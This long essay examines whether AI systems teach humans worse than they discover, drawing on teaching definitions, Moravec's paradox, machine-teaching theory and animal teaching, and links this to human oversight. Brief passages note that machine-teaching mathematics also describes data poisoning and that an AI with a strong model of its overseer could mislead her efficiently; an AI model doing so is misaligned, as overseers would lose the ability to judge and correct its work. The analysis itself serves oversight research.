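# Is teaching humans an especially hard capability for AI, and what follows for oversight

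## What counts as teaching, and why oversight may depend on it

Teaching means adjusting one's behaviour to another individual so that they learn something sooner or better than they otherwise would. Parents teach infants, master weavers teach apprentices, and older children teach younger ones. Biologists have found teaching in a few other species, but none teaches as much, or about as many things, as humans do.

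AI systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that no person had found, while people remain responsible for what those systems do. Someone who has to approve a result, or act on it, usually has to learn something about it first, and the obvious teacher is the system that found it. One view is that AI will, by default, discover things faster than it can teach them, because teaching is an old human talent of just the sort that machines lack.

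### Two definitions

The functional definition of teaching comes from biology. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, wanted a test that would work on animals, which can't be interviewed. Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, lists three conditions in their test: the behaviour depends on the presence of a naive learner, it brings the teacher no immediate benefit (and may leave the teacher worse off), and it demonstrably helps the learner to learn. None of these conditions concerns the teacher's mind. Caro and Hauser stated explicitly that an animal teacher need not track the pupil's changing skill or attribute mental states to the pupil, since natural selection could favour guided instruction without either.

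Many psychologists prefer a mentalistic definition, which identifies teaching by what the teacher is trying to do. *Teaching, naturally* (Strauss, Calero and Sigman, 2014) defines a teacher as a knowledgeable person who recognises a gap between their own knowledge and someone else's and intentionally acts to close it. This definition requires mindreading, also called theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or wants.

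The two definitions classify most lessons the same way but differ on failed ones. *Teaching and knowledge* (Fisher and Tallant, 2023) describes a swimming teacher, Sally, who demonstrates the strokes every week, talks about breathing and sometimes holds her pupil, Bob, up in the pool. Bob never learns to swim. On the mentalistic definition, Sally was teaching the whole time, and Strauss and colleagues say that they do not tie teaching to its results. On the functional definition, no teaching took place, because Bob learned nothing. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) identifies failed teaching as the main difference in what the two definitions cover. Ordinary English allows both uses, since we can say that Sally was teaching Bob even though she never taught him to swim.

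Both definitions are hard to apply when the teacher is a machine. Whether an AI system intends anything is disputed, but we can find out whether a student learned without settling that. The biologists' condition about cost is no easier to apply, since it is unclear what would count as an immediate benefit to a chatbot. The effect on the learner is still a usable criterion, because an experimenter can measure it. An overseer who learns nothing from a conscientious explanation is in Bob's position, even if the explainer meant well.

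Still, the psychologists have a point about how the effect comes about, because a teacher who doesn't know what the pupil already knows has to guess. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make this case for AI in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They argue that a system that knew nothing about its user might get simple ideas across by putting great effort into one all-purpose explanation, but would depend on luck or verbosity for anything complex. They want the system to keep an estimate of what the user knows and where the user is confused. This estimate is a learner model, and it could work whether or not anything in the machine counts as mindreading.

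Requiring that the behaviour be adjusted to a learner also excludes some things people learn from. Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, give the example of someone in a forager camp who sees a poisonous snake and yells "snake". The others may well learn something, but the person was warning them, and the learning is a by-product. Similarly, a mathematician might learn a great deal from a machine-written proof laid out so that a computer program can check every step, but its form is suited to the checker and not adjusted to her.

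### One wrong line of algebra

Suppose a student solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12 as the next line. The 3 should have multiplied both terms in the bracket, giving 3x − 6 = 12 and so x = 6. A tutor, human or machine, could reply in at least four ways.

The tutor could simply answer that x is 6. That finishes the exercise, but the student may make the same mistake at the next bracket. Or the tutor could demonstrate by working through 5(y − 1) = 20 line by line. The student would see the correct procedure but have to work out for herself which part she had been getting wrong. Or the tutor could explain that the bracket stands for three lots of "x minus 2", so there are three lots of the 2 as well as three lots of the x. If she follows that, she can apply it to any bracket.

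The tutor could instead persuade the student by saying, "It's 3x − 6. I've marked thousands of these, trust me." The student may well believe the right answer as a result, but the same appeal would have worked just as well for 3x − 5, because none of it is about brackets.

Demonstrating and explaining can both be ways of teaching, and Strauss and colleagues count them as such. When children teach a friend a game, those aged three and a half mostly demonstrate it, and five-year-olds mostly explain the rules. But whether a demonstration or an explanation is teaching depends on whether the tutor chose it because of something about this student. Two students can write the same wrong line for different reasons. One knows the rule and was hurrying, so "look at your second line again" is enough, and a full explanation would waste her time. The other thinks that a number outside a bracket multiplies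 only the term next to it. The tutor might ask him what 3(x − 2) and 3x − 2 each equal when x is 5. He gets 9 and 13, sees that the expressions cannot be the same, and has to work out why.

Help of that second sort is called scaffolding, which is temporary support that leaves the reasoning to the learner. Strauss and colleagues take a simple rule for adjusting it from earlier work on children as teachers. If the learner succeeds, the teacher offers less help next time, and if the learner fails, the teacher takes more control. Following this rule means updating the learner model after every move, which seven-year-olds do quite well.

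Persuasion can be as well adapted to its audience as teaching, and good persuasion generally is. But it does not make the student better at telling a correct line of algebra from a wrong one. Oversight depends on that kind of skill, because most of an overseer's job is telling correct work from incorrect work.

### Large language models and oversight

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, or LLMs. A developer trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then uses examples and rewards to tune it to answer questions, reason in steps and carry out tasks with software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The writing includes textbooks, worked solutions and patient answers to confused people, so an LLM has plenty of teaching to imitate. Its information about a particular student comes from the conversation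 so far and any notes the product keeps between conversations. Kim and colleagues regard even the conversation alone as an implicit learner model, as when a system takes account of a user's earlier remark that gravitational waves are new to them.

Oversight is people's ability to judge what an AI system has done and to approve, correct or stop it based on that judgement. A manager who approves whatever the system does therefore has authority over it but is not overseeing it.

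The judgement requires understanding. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, divide the understanding that a scientific community needs into three parts. Comprehension is being able to explain a claim, its methods and its limits. Critical assessment is being able to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means that the community can still do the work without depending wholly on one AI system. They think that people can often comprehend AI results, but that heavy reliance on AI more readily weakens the other two. They also distinguish understanding from knowledge. A person can know that a theorem is true because a reliable source said so, but to understand it they have to grasp for themselves why it is true. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that a repository containing an answer is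 a resource that people still need the means to use.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, take a reasonably practical test for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. The student who understands brackets can see that 3x − 2 is too big before she solves anything. By the same test, a discovery can be made without adding to anyone's understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine an AI finding the best energy-storage material yet. Chemists could use it to make a better battery, but they would gain no new understanding if they could not use the underlying principles anywhere else.

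### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place, the worry about teaching and oversight looks like this:

1. Human teaching rests on evolved capacities.
2. Evolved capacities are hard to reproduce in machines.
3. Therefore AI will be weaker at teaching than at discovery.
4. Overseers need to be taught what AI finds.
5. Therefore oversight will fall behind.

People can accept the conclusion without accepting the biological argument about where teaching came from. Kim and colleagues warn that rapid progress in LLMs may outpace human understanding, and Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, fears that AI-generated science will use concepts that do not map onto human ones. The first three lines of argument add a reason to expect this gap to persist. If they are right, teaching is hard for machines in a way that discovery is not.

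The evidence on line 1 comes from other animals, child development and anthropology. Researchers disagree about whether people inherit a specific capacity to teach or learn to teach from their culture. In *Why do we teach?*, Pensiero (2026) proposes a third explanation, that teaching is a by-product of a general tendency to cooperate. Line 2 depends on theory and on the record of engineers' attempts to build other evolved abilities.

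Line 3 follows from the first two only if a machine would have to teach the way people do and discovery relies less on evolved capacities than teaching does. This gives more weight to the direct evidence from laboratory tests of AI teachers, classroom trials, and experiments in which a machine tries to pass on something that no person knew.

Line 4 depends on what overseers have to do. Heidari and Mohseni defend a strong version of it. They argue that an AI system's past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a new field or show that the system is pursuing human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not rest wholly on the system itself, and until such independent confirmation exists, they say, the check needs people who understand the result. Yet people already rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Heidari and Mohseni themselves cite lithium and the long history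 of general anaesthesia, and Carter cites the diabetes drug metformin. Doctors accept such treatments because patients get better in trials. The useful evidence on line 4 therefore concerns when people can check a result without understanding it, and what they miss when they do.

AI systems produced a great deal of new mathematics in 2026, so we can now check line 5 against how long people took to absorb it. The line also assumes that overseers can learn only from the AI. If a few specialists can work out what an AI has found, they can teach the rest of us in the ordinary way.

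### Three claims that sound alike

"AI is bad at teaching" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The claim that teaching is especially hard for AI can mean that AI teaches worse than people do. This version of the claim compares two teachers on the same material and is the easiest to test. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) reports how LLMs performed on the Graph Teaching task, a laboratory exercise that people had also done. Most of the LLMs scored close to a computed ideal teacher that reasons correctly about the learner, and their scores overlapped with those of the better human teachers. This is evidence against the claim, at least for one small, artificial task.

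The claim that teaching is especially hard for AI can mean that AI teaches worse than it discovers. This compares two abilities of the same system, so it could be true even of an AI that teaches calculus better than any human tutor, if that AI can also prove in a week a theorem that specialists need a year to digest. *TeachBench* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. It had LLM teachers instruct simulated students on material from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, measured how much the students improved, and concluded that teaching ability is distinct from problem-solving ability. But solving exam questions is very different from discovery. And because the students were also LLMs and no human teachers took part, the experiment doesn't show whether human teachers would have done better.

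Or it can mean that human learning is the limit, however good the teacher. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argues for this with an example from particle physics, his own field. Neural networks identify the decay products of top quarks better than methods built on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few readable quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone, and he expects the difference to grow. Krenn and colleagues had proposed that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a human expert. Schwartz thinks this is backwards: "We should not be expected to teach calculus to a cat". He looks forward to reading AI papers that go beyond what he can follow.

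The limit might also be time rather than intelligence. Carter recalls a short story in which AI research produces eight million papers a day. Physicists would fall behind even if every paper were perfectly clear.

Line 3 of the argument claims that AI teaches worse than it discovers. Comparing an AI tutor with a human one in a school algebra class can neither establish nor refute this claim. Someone who agrees with Schwartz doesn't need the first three lines, because the learner's limits alone are enough to get from line 4 to line 5. The remedy also depends on the source of the problem. If the AI teaches poorly, a developer can train it to teach better or hire people to do the explaining. If discovery is simply running ahead of explanation, the developer can put more of the machine's effort into explaining or slow the discovering down. If the main limit is the learner's ability to understand,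 better teaching will not be enough, and overseers will need a way to check results they cannot follow.

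## What theory predicts about machines as teachers

The idea that evolved capacities are hard to reproduce in machines resembles what AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks the paradox is mistaken, quotes this passage and Moravec's explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology.

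The explanation is evolutionary. Animals have spent about a billion years getting good at sensing and moving, so people do both superbly and hardly notice. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "a new trick" that we have not yet mastered. It feels difficult because we are bad at it, so a machine can match us without being very good at it.

We should expect machines to discover things long before they can explain them if teaching is hard for machines, like seeing and walking, but not if it is relatively easy for them, like checkers.

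### Erdil's tests, applied to teaching

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks Moravec was partly right that older skills are harder for AI, but that age alone can't explain the difficulty. Basic communication is very old, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. Erdil expects a skill to be hard for AI if it is old and natural selection has also strongly favored it, because only then will evolution have had the time and pressure to find an excellent design. Communication fails the second condition, he argues, because being good at it brings little advantage when everyone around you is bad at it.

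He also suggests that if the best performers at a skill are hardly better than the median, evolution has probably optimized it, because strong selection tends to leave people much alike. Metabolic efficiency, for example, varies much less between people than mathematical productivity, which can easily differ tenfold between two mathematicians. The brain's better algorithms matter less, however, when a machine has more examples of a skill to learn from. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science relatively early, and the AI mathematics of 2026 fits that forecast.

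Teaching gives mixed results on these tests. Researchers disagree about how old teaching is. If human teaching depends on language, it is no older than language. Erdil counts language as new, and machines learned it before they learned to fold laundry.

The case for strong selection is better for teaching than for communication. A parent whose children learn sooner which plants are poisonous will probably have more grandchildren, whether or not the neighbours teach well. But the genome limits what selection could have built. Erdil points out that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses and the genome only about 3 billion base pairs, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. So people could inherit an urge to show things to children, but not the knowledge of how to explain fractions.

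The variation between teachers is hard to interpret. Nearly every five-year-old can explain the rules of a game to a friend, which looks like the low variation of an evolved skill, but plenty of distinguished professors are bad at explaining quantum mechanics. Differences in pupils' results don't settle how much teachers vary in skill at explaining, since they also reflect how well a teacher keeps order and how much work the pupils do themselves. A tenfold difference between teachers may also be impossible to observe if no pupil can learn ten times as fast. Taken at face value, though, Erdil's sign suggests that explaining quantum mechanics should be easier for a machine than explaining the rules of a game.

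Erdil mentions teachers only briefly, as people who usually work in person but whose jobs don't need complex perception or dexterity. One objection is that noticing a puzzled face is the sort of perception that evolution has refined. A text-based tutor doesn't see the student's face and has to rely on what the student types.

Teaching looks easiest for AI in terms of data, at least for familiar subjects, because textbooks, lectures and answers to homework questions exist in enormous quantities. But most of this material records only the teacher's half of the exchange. A textbook doesn't show where readers got stuck or what finally helped them. There are no recorded lessons for superhuman knowledge, meaning knowledge that an AI system can use but no person yet has. An AI may learn general habits of explaining from thousands of explanations of the chain rule, but it has no example to copy when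 it explains its own new theorem.

So Erdil's refinement only weakly supports the claim that teaching is especially hard for machines. That support is strongest for knowledge that nobody has taught before.

### Narayanan's objection

In January 2026, Narayanan called the paradox "neither true nor useful". He says nobody has tested it properly, because that would require a fair sample of all tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and most of those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They focus on the tasks where people and machines differ, so the pattern they find reflects the tasks they chose. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could have without the older abilities underneath it. He warns against relying on the paradox for reassurance, because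 computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

Two recent experiments partly test this prediction. The first, *CogToM* (2026), is a benchmark of mindreading, an ability that teachers use. It compared the accuracy of LLMs on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. For most kinds of task, the models were more accurate where the experts agreed more often, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But on one group of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged only 30% to 80%. The models scored below 30% on some tasks where the experts always agreed. Expert agreement is a rough measure of how easy a task is, and Narayanan's complaint about sampling still applies because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks.

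*Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 LLMs the small tasks that behavioural economists use to make people work in experiments. The models were perfect at addition but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which the paper attributes to known architectural limits on counting in LLMs. The result resembles Moravec's pattern, but natural selection can hardly have favoured counting zeros in grids. Evidently, a task can be easy for us and hard for a machine even if we didn't evolve to do it.

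Narayanan guesses that AI improves fastest where it gets quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics now has similar feedback, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Feedback on teaching is slower, because the test of a lesson is whether a person learned from it, which may take an afternoon or a term to find out.

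This is a reason, unrelated to evolution, to expect AI to discover better than it teaches. Developers can try to avoid the delay by using LLMs as stand-in students, as *TeachBench* did, but LLMs are poor at imitating struggling students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models misjudged which questions students find hard and could not suppress what they knew in order to imitate someone weaker. Larger models agreed more with one another, but their estimates did not reliably get closer to students' actual difficulties. However, the experiment used simple prompts and did not train any model on real students' answers, which might well help.

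### A thousand examples, or two

Computer scientists have also studied teaching directly, as a problem of choosing what to show a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a simple case. A threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1. We can think of it as the dose of a drug below which every dose is safe and above which every dose is toxic. The learner knows all this and wants to find the threshold to within 0.001.

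If a learner sees n random examples, the doses lie about 1/n apart on average, and the learner knows only that the threshold falls between the highest safe dose and the lowest toxic one it has seen. Narrowing that gap to 0.001 takes around 1,000 examples.

A learner who can choose which doses to test does much better. She tries 0.5, and if that is safe she tries 0.75, halving the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings reduce the range to 1/1,024.

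A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3705 needs only two examples: 0.3700 is safe and 0.3710 is toxic. Two are enough however much precision the learner wants. Without a teacher, a learner who wanted accuracy of one part in a billion would need about a billion random examples, or about 30 if it chose its own tests.

The learner who halves the range is doing what an experimenter does, so in this simple setting discovering the threshold takes ten tests, while learning it from a teacher takes two examples. The argument about oversight assumes the reverse. Once a machine has found the threshold, it can teach it with almost no extra work.

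Other lessons are much longer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a measure of this called the teaching dimension. Take a set of possible concepts, and for each one find the smallest collection of labelled examples that fits it and none of the others. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these smallest collections. In symbols, for a set of concepts C,

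TD(C) = max over c in C of (the size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits).

If the threshold can be at any of 1,000 marked places, the teaching dimension is 2. The examples must work for any learner who considers only concepts consistent with the examples shown. This requirement prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing beforehand that showing example 12 means "concept 12", which would reduce every lesson to one example.

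Goldman and Kearns also describe a simple set of concepts that can be hard to teach, which we can illustrate with mushrooms. Suppose there are 100 species, and the learner knows that either all of them are safe or exactly one is poisonous. If number 37 is poisonous, the teacher only has to show her number 37. If all are safe, the teacher has to show her all 100, because after 99 the last one might still be poisonous. This set of 101 concepts therefore has a teaching dimension of 100. If we remove the concept "all safe", it drops to 1.

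An overseer who wants to know that a system never misbehaves is in the position of the learner whose mushrooms are all safe. The teacher could tell her they are safe, but unless it can also give her a reason that she can check, she has to take the teacher's word for it.

Some rules that are short to write down also take a very large number of examples to teach. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that for some compact logical formulas this number grows exponentially with the formula's size. He also described concepts for which finding the best set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. So knowing the concept is not enough to find the best set, even for a very fast computer, although a decent set may be much easier to find. These results apply only to teaching by labelled examples, not to cases where the learner can read the formula.

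The wider field is called machine teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes it as the inverse of machine learning. A machine learner starts from data and looks for a model, while a machine teacher starts from the model it wants the learner to end up with and looks for the data. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem roughly as

choose D to minimise risk(A(D)) + η × cost(D).

Here D is the lesson and A is the learner's way of turning lessons into beliefs. The risk is how far those beliefs are from the target, and η sets how heavily the teacher penalizes a long or tiring lesson.

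The target need not be true. Zhu and colleagues use the same mathematics for data poisoning, in which an attacker might, for example, add chosen emails to a spam filter's training data so that certain spam gets through. The better the attacker knows the learning algorithm A, the better the attack works. An AI system with an excellent model of its overseer could therefore teach or mislead her very efficiently.

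### Teachers and learners who allow for each other

Unlike the learner in Goldman and Kearns's model, people consider why they are being shown particular examples. If a friend teaching you the word "dog" points to a poodle, a Great Dane and a terrier, you assume the variety is deliberate.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this into a pair of equations. Write h for a hypothesis that the learner might believe and d for the examples that the teacher might show:

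P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher picks examples in proportion to how strongly they lead the learner to the right hypothesis. The parameter α controls how strongly the teacher favors the best examples, and Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule. The learner starts from how plausible each hypothesis seemed beforehand, P(h), and weighs it by how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples if that hypothesis were true. Each equation contains the other, so one solves them by computing each in turn until the values stop changing.

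Shafto and colleagues work through a small version, which we can picture as three squares in a row. A hidden bar covers one square, two neighbouring squares or all three, so there are six possibilities, all equally likely at first. The teacher may uncover two squares to show whether the bar covers each one.

Suppose the bar covers all three squares. If the teacher shows that the left and middle squares are covered, the right square may or may not be, so the learner gives the full bar a probability of 0.5. The same happens with the middle and right squares. If the teacher shows the two end squares, only the full bar fits, so the learner gives it a probability of 1. The teacher picks each pair in proportion to these probabilities, which means picking the two ends with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5 and each of the other pairs with probability 0.25. Always picking the ends would be better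 if the teacher were sure how the learner thinks. Shafto and colleagues prefer the proportional rule because it works better when the teacher is wrong about that.

The learner sees that the left square is covered and the right one is not, so the bar covers either the left square alone or the left and middle squares. If someone had picked the examples at random, the two would be equally likely. But a teacher whose bar covered only the left square had two other pairs that would each have identified the bar, and would have chosen this pair with probability 0.5/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.2. A teacher whose bar covered two squares had no pair that identified it, and would have chosen this one with probability 1/3. Because the teacher didn't show a pair that identified the bar, the learner's belief in the two-square bar rises from 0.5 to (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/5) = 0.625. It keeps rising towards 1 if teacher and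 learner keep allowing for each other's reasoning in this way.

People teach in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues had 73 undergraduates play a two-dimensional version in which the hidden shape was a rectangle. Those acting as teachers put most of their inside points in the corners and nearly all of their outside points close to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles that fit this pattern, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner needs six well-placed points to be certain of a rectangle from the examples alone, but one who trusts the teacher to be helpful can make a strong guess from two.

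A computer can solve the two equations if it has a list of the hypotheses the learner is considering and an estimate of how plausible she finds each one. LLMs already come close to an ideal teacher of this type on the Graph Teaching task. People's teaching instincts are also not a particularly high standard. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz) compared ordinary people teaching a robot with the theoretically best strategy. Left to themselves, people fell short of that strategy in several ways, and they could teach much faster when they used it. The robot was an easy case in one respect, because its designers knew exactly how it learned.

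### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Zhu and colleagues give a numerical example of what happens when the teacher does not know this. The learner has to work out what number a device multiplies its input by, and the true answer is 1. Shown an input x and an output y, she estimates xy/(x² + λ), where a larger λ shrinks the estimate more towards zero. A teacher who thinks that λ is 1 compensates by exaggerating, and shows an input of 1 with an output of 2, so that the estimate is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. But if the learner's λ is really 2, her estimate is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

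The teacher in this example gives false data to produce a true belief. This would certainly raise ethical questions in oversight, and Zhu and colleagues note that it may raise them in education.

They suggest asking the learner a question. If she predicts an output of 2 for an input of 3, the teacher can tell that her estimate is two thirds and that her λ must be 2. The teacher could then have taught her correctly by giving an output of 3 in the original example.

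*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the teacher knows nothing about how the learner represents the problem and can't interact with her, no choice of examples is better than a random one. In the drug threshold example, the lesson would grow from two examples back towards a thousand. If the teacher can interact with the learner, near-optimal teaching becomes possible again. The result without interaction is a worst case, since a teacher always knows something about human readers. Still, a long AI-written paper teaches without interaction, and its readers would probably do better if they could question the system that wrote it.

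Some mistakes about the learner also matter more than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares mistakes about what the learner already believes with mistakes about how fast she learns. The first kind does limited damage. If the teacher's estimates of her initial beliefs are all within 20% of the truth, her final error is at most one and a half times what the teacher was aiming for. But even a small mistake about her learning rate can leave her no more accurate than a coin toss, mostly because the teacher misjudges her progress and stops at the wrong time. Devidze and colleagues recommend checking her actual progress, as good tutors already do.

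A deeper mismatch arises when teacher and learner judge similarity differently. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this with 480 people in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. A machine teacher labelled one object from each category in a grid, and the learner then had to sort the objects into those categories. The teacher chose its examples using its own arrangement of the objects, which could be close to the learner's or badly scrambled. Learners did about as well with an error-free teacher whose arrangement matched theirs poorly (0.3 on a similarity scale) as with one whose arrangement matched well (0.8) but who got 40% of the labels wrong.

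A machine that knows more than we do may be more accurate because it groups things in ways that people don't, as with the neural networks that beat physicists' methods on top quarks. In that case, more accuracy could make it a worse teacher. The machine could try to adapt to its audience. In computer simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, teachers that adapted did very well with a single student, but the benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because one set of examples had to serve everybody. An AI system can at least give each overseer a separate lesson, which few human experts have time to do.

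### When the learner forgets

The two-example lesson for the drug threshold also assumes that the learner remembers both doses exactly. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, studied what happens when she doesn't. They recruited 600 people online to sort horizontal lines into two categories. Long lines generally belonged to one and short lines to the other, with some randomness near the boundary. Each person trained on 20 lines, then sorted 60 test lines without feedback.

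To design the training, Patil and colleagues used a standard psychological model in which a person classifies a new line by comparing it with remembered ones. They set the model up in two ways. One version could draw on everything it had seen, and the other had a limited ability to retrieve memories, which they fitted to data from earlier human learners. They then compared four sets of training lines. This is the share of test lines that each version of the model would get wrong:

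| Training lines | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The categories are partly random, so no learner could get an error rate below 21.6%. The unlimited learner reaches that rate with any of the three designed sets. The limited learner does badly when the clumps are close to the boundary, because she confuses the remembered lines with one another.

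People resembled the limited learner. Those who trained on the distant clumps or the spread-out lines did best, with no significant difference between the two groups. Those who trained close to the boundary did significantly worse than people given random lines, even though the random lines came with some misleading feedback. Nearly all participants (97%) could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer, so eyesight wasn't the problem.

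For a person, examples clumped close to the boundary are like being told that "0.3700 is safe and 0.3710 is toxic". So a lesson that is perfect for a machine can be worse for a person than one nobody designed. A teacher can avoid this without an evolved instinct. Patil and colleagues got good lessons from the same optimisation by giving it a more realistic model of the learner. But someone first had to measure human memory, by fitting three numbers for a task about the length of lines. Nobody has a comparable model of how a specialist takes in a new theory.

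### When the learner lacks the concept

In every model so far, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The drug learner, for example, already knows that there is a threshold and only has to learn where it is.

The three-square example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the bar has a hole in it and covers the left and right squares but not the middle one. The learner has never imagined such a bar. If the teacher shows her that the two end squares are covered, she concludes that the bar covers all three. If the teacher shows her that the left square is covered and the middle one is empty, she concludes that it covers only the left. If she sees the middle and right squares, she concludes that it covers only the right. Every possible two-square lesson leaves her certain of something false. Bayes' rule can't correct her, because it multiplies by each hypothesis's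 starting probability, and hers for a bar with a hole is zero. If the teacher then shows her the third square, none of her hypotheses fits, and she at least finds out that something is wrong.

Shafto and colleagues leave the teaching of novel concepts to future work. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* summarises the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's theory of how people acquire such concepts, in which a new concept begins as an empty label and concrete cases later give it meaning. For example, a statistics student can learn that "alpha" and "the critical value" move in opposite directions before knowing what either is.

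Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, studied a related process, in which people store a simple idea and then use it as part of a more complicated one. In four experiments with 570 people, the order of the evidence changed what people learned from it, and some orders misled them. Simple things don't always have to come first, though. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* found that people learning to combine several cues into one judgement did better when training presented the cues one at a time than all together, but building up from one cue to three was no better than going down from three to one. Order probably matters most when a later idea contains an earlier one.

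A machine with a new concept to teach therefore needs more than well-chosen examples. It has to work out which intermediate ideas its overseer is missing, put them in a workable order, and check that she understands each one before using it in the next. Mathematicians do this for their students over several years, with a syllabus that earlier teachers have tested. No such syllabus exists for a concept that no person has ever held, so the machine has to develop one by testing it on people, which can go no faster than people learn.

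## Teaching in other animals

The strongest evidence of teaching in other animals comes from ants, meerkats and two species of bird, while biologists still disagree about whether chimpanzees teach. This suggests that teaching doesn't depend mainly on intelligence, since we would otherwise expect our closest relatives to be the best animal teachers.

Caro and Hauser's three conditions for teaching, which concern the novice's presence, the teacher's benefit and the novice's learning, are hard to meet. *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird* (Taylor, 2021) notes that none of the many reports they reviewed in 1992 fitted exactly. Some reports did not describe how the animal behaved when no novice was around. *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins (Leontopithecus rosalia)* (Troisi, Hoppitt and colleagues, 2018) counted four species that met the conditions.

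### Four species that pass

Meerkats are small mongooses from southern Africa that eat scorpions, whose sting can kill them. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* (Burdett, Dean and Ronfard, 2017) describes how adults bring the youngest pups dead scorpions, give older pups live ones with the sting removed, and eventually let them tackle intact ones under supervision.

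Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, showed that adults adjust the prey they bring to the pups' begging calls, which change with age. When the researchers played the calls of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults started bringing live prey that the pups couldn't yet handle. Playing young pups' calls to a group with older pups had the opposite effect. The researchers then gave some pups four live, stingless scorpions a day for three days, while their siblings got dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. The pups given live scorpions became faster and more skilful at handling them. Adults lose time and food by giving pups this practice. When prey escapes, they recapture it for the pup only about a quarter of the time, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*.

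A meerkat's learner model is therefore based on little more than the sound of a pup's voice. That is normally enough, because the voice is a good guide to the pup's age, and age is a good guide to skill.

An ant of the species *Temnothorax albipennis* that knows where food is teaches another the route by leading it there in a tandem run. The follower stops often and turns in loops, apparently to look around, and the leader waits for a tap from the follower's antennae. Franks and Richardson (2006), in *Teaching in tandem-running ants*, identified this as teaching with feedback in both directions. In their laboratory colonies, which had sugar solution about 15 cm from the nest, leaders took four times as long to reach it as they did alone, Science News' *Little Professor* reports. Followers found the food more than a minute sooner than they would have alone, according to Scientific American's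 *Teacher Ants Show Students the Way to Food*, and often went on to lead others.

An ant can also pick up a nestmate and carry her to the food, which is three times faster than a tandem run. But carried ants don't learn the way, possibly because they travel upside down and backwards, as Live Science's *Ant School* explains. Similarly, telling the algebra student that x is 6 provides the answer without teaching the student how to solve the equation.

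The leader needs very little information about her pupil. According to the University of Bristol's *Nature paper: Ants teach each other a lesson*, if an experimenter removes the follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second, she carries on. Similar behaviour in other insects may not be teaching. Schultheiss, Raderschall and Narendra (2015), in *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, removed the leaders from tandem runs of an Australian species, and many followers went straight to the right tree because they already knew the way. Termites also run in tandem, but *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors* found that a termite follower sends its leader almost no information once the run is under way.

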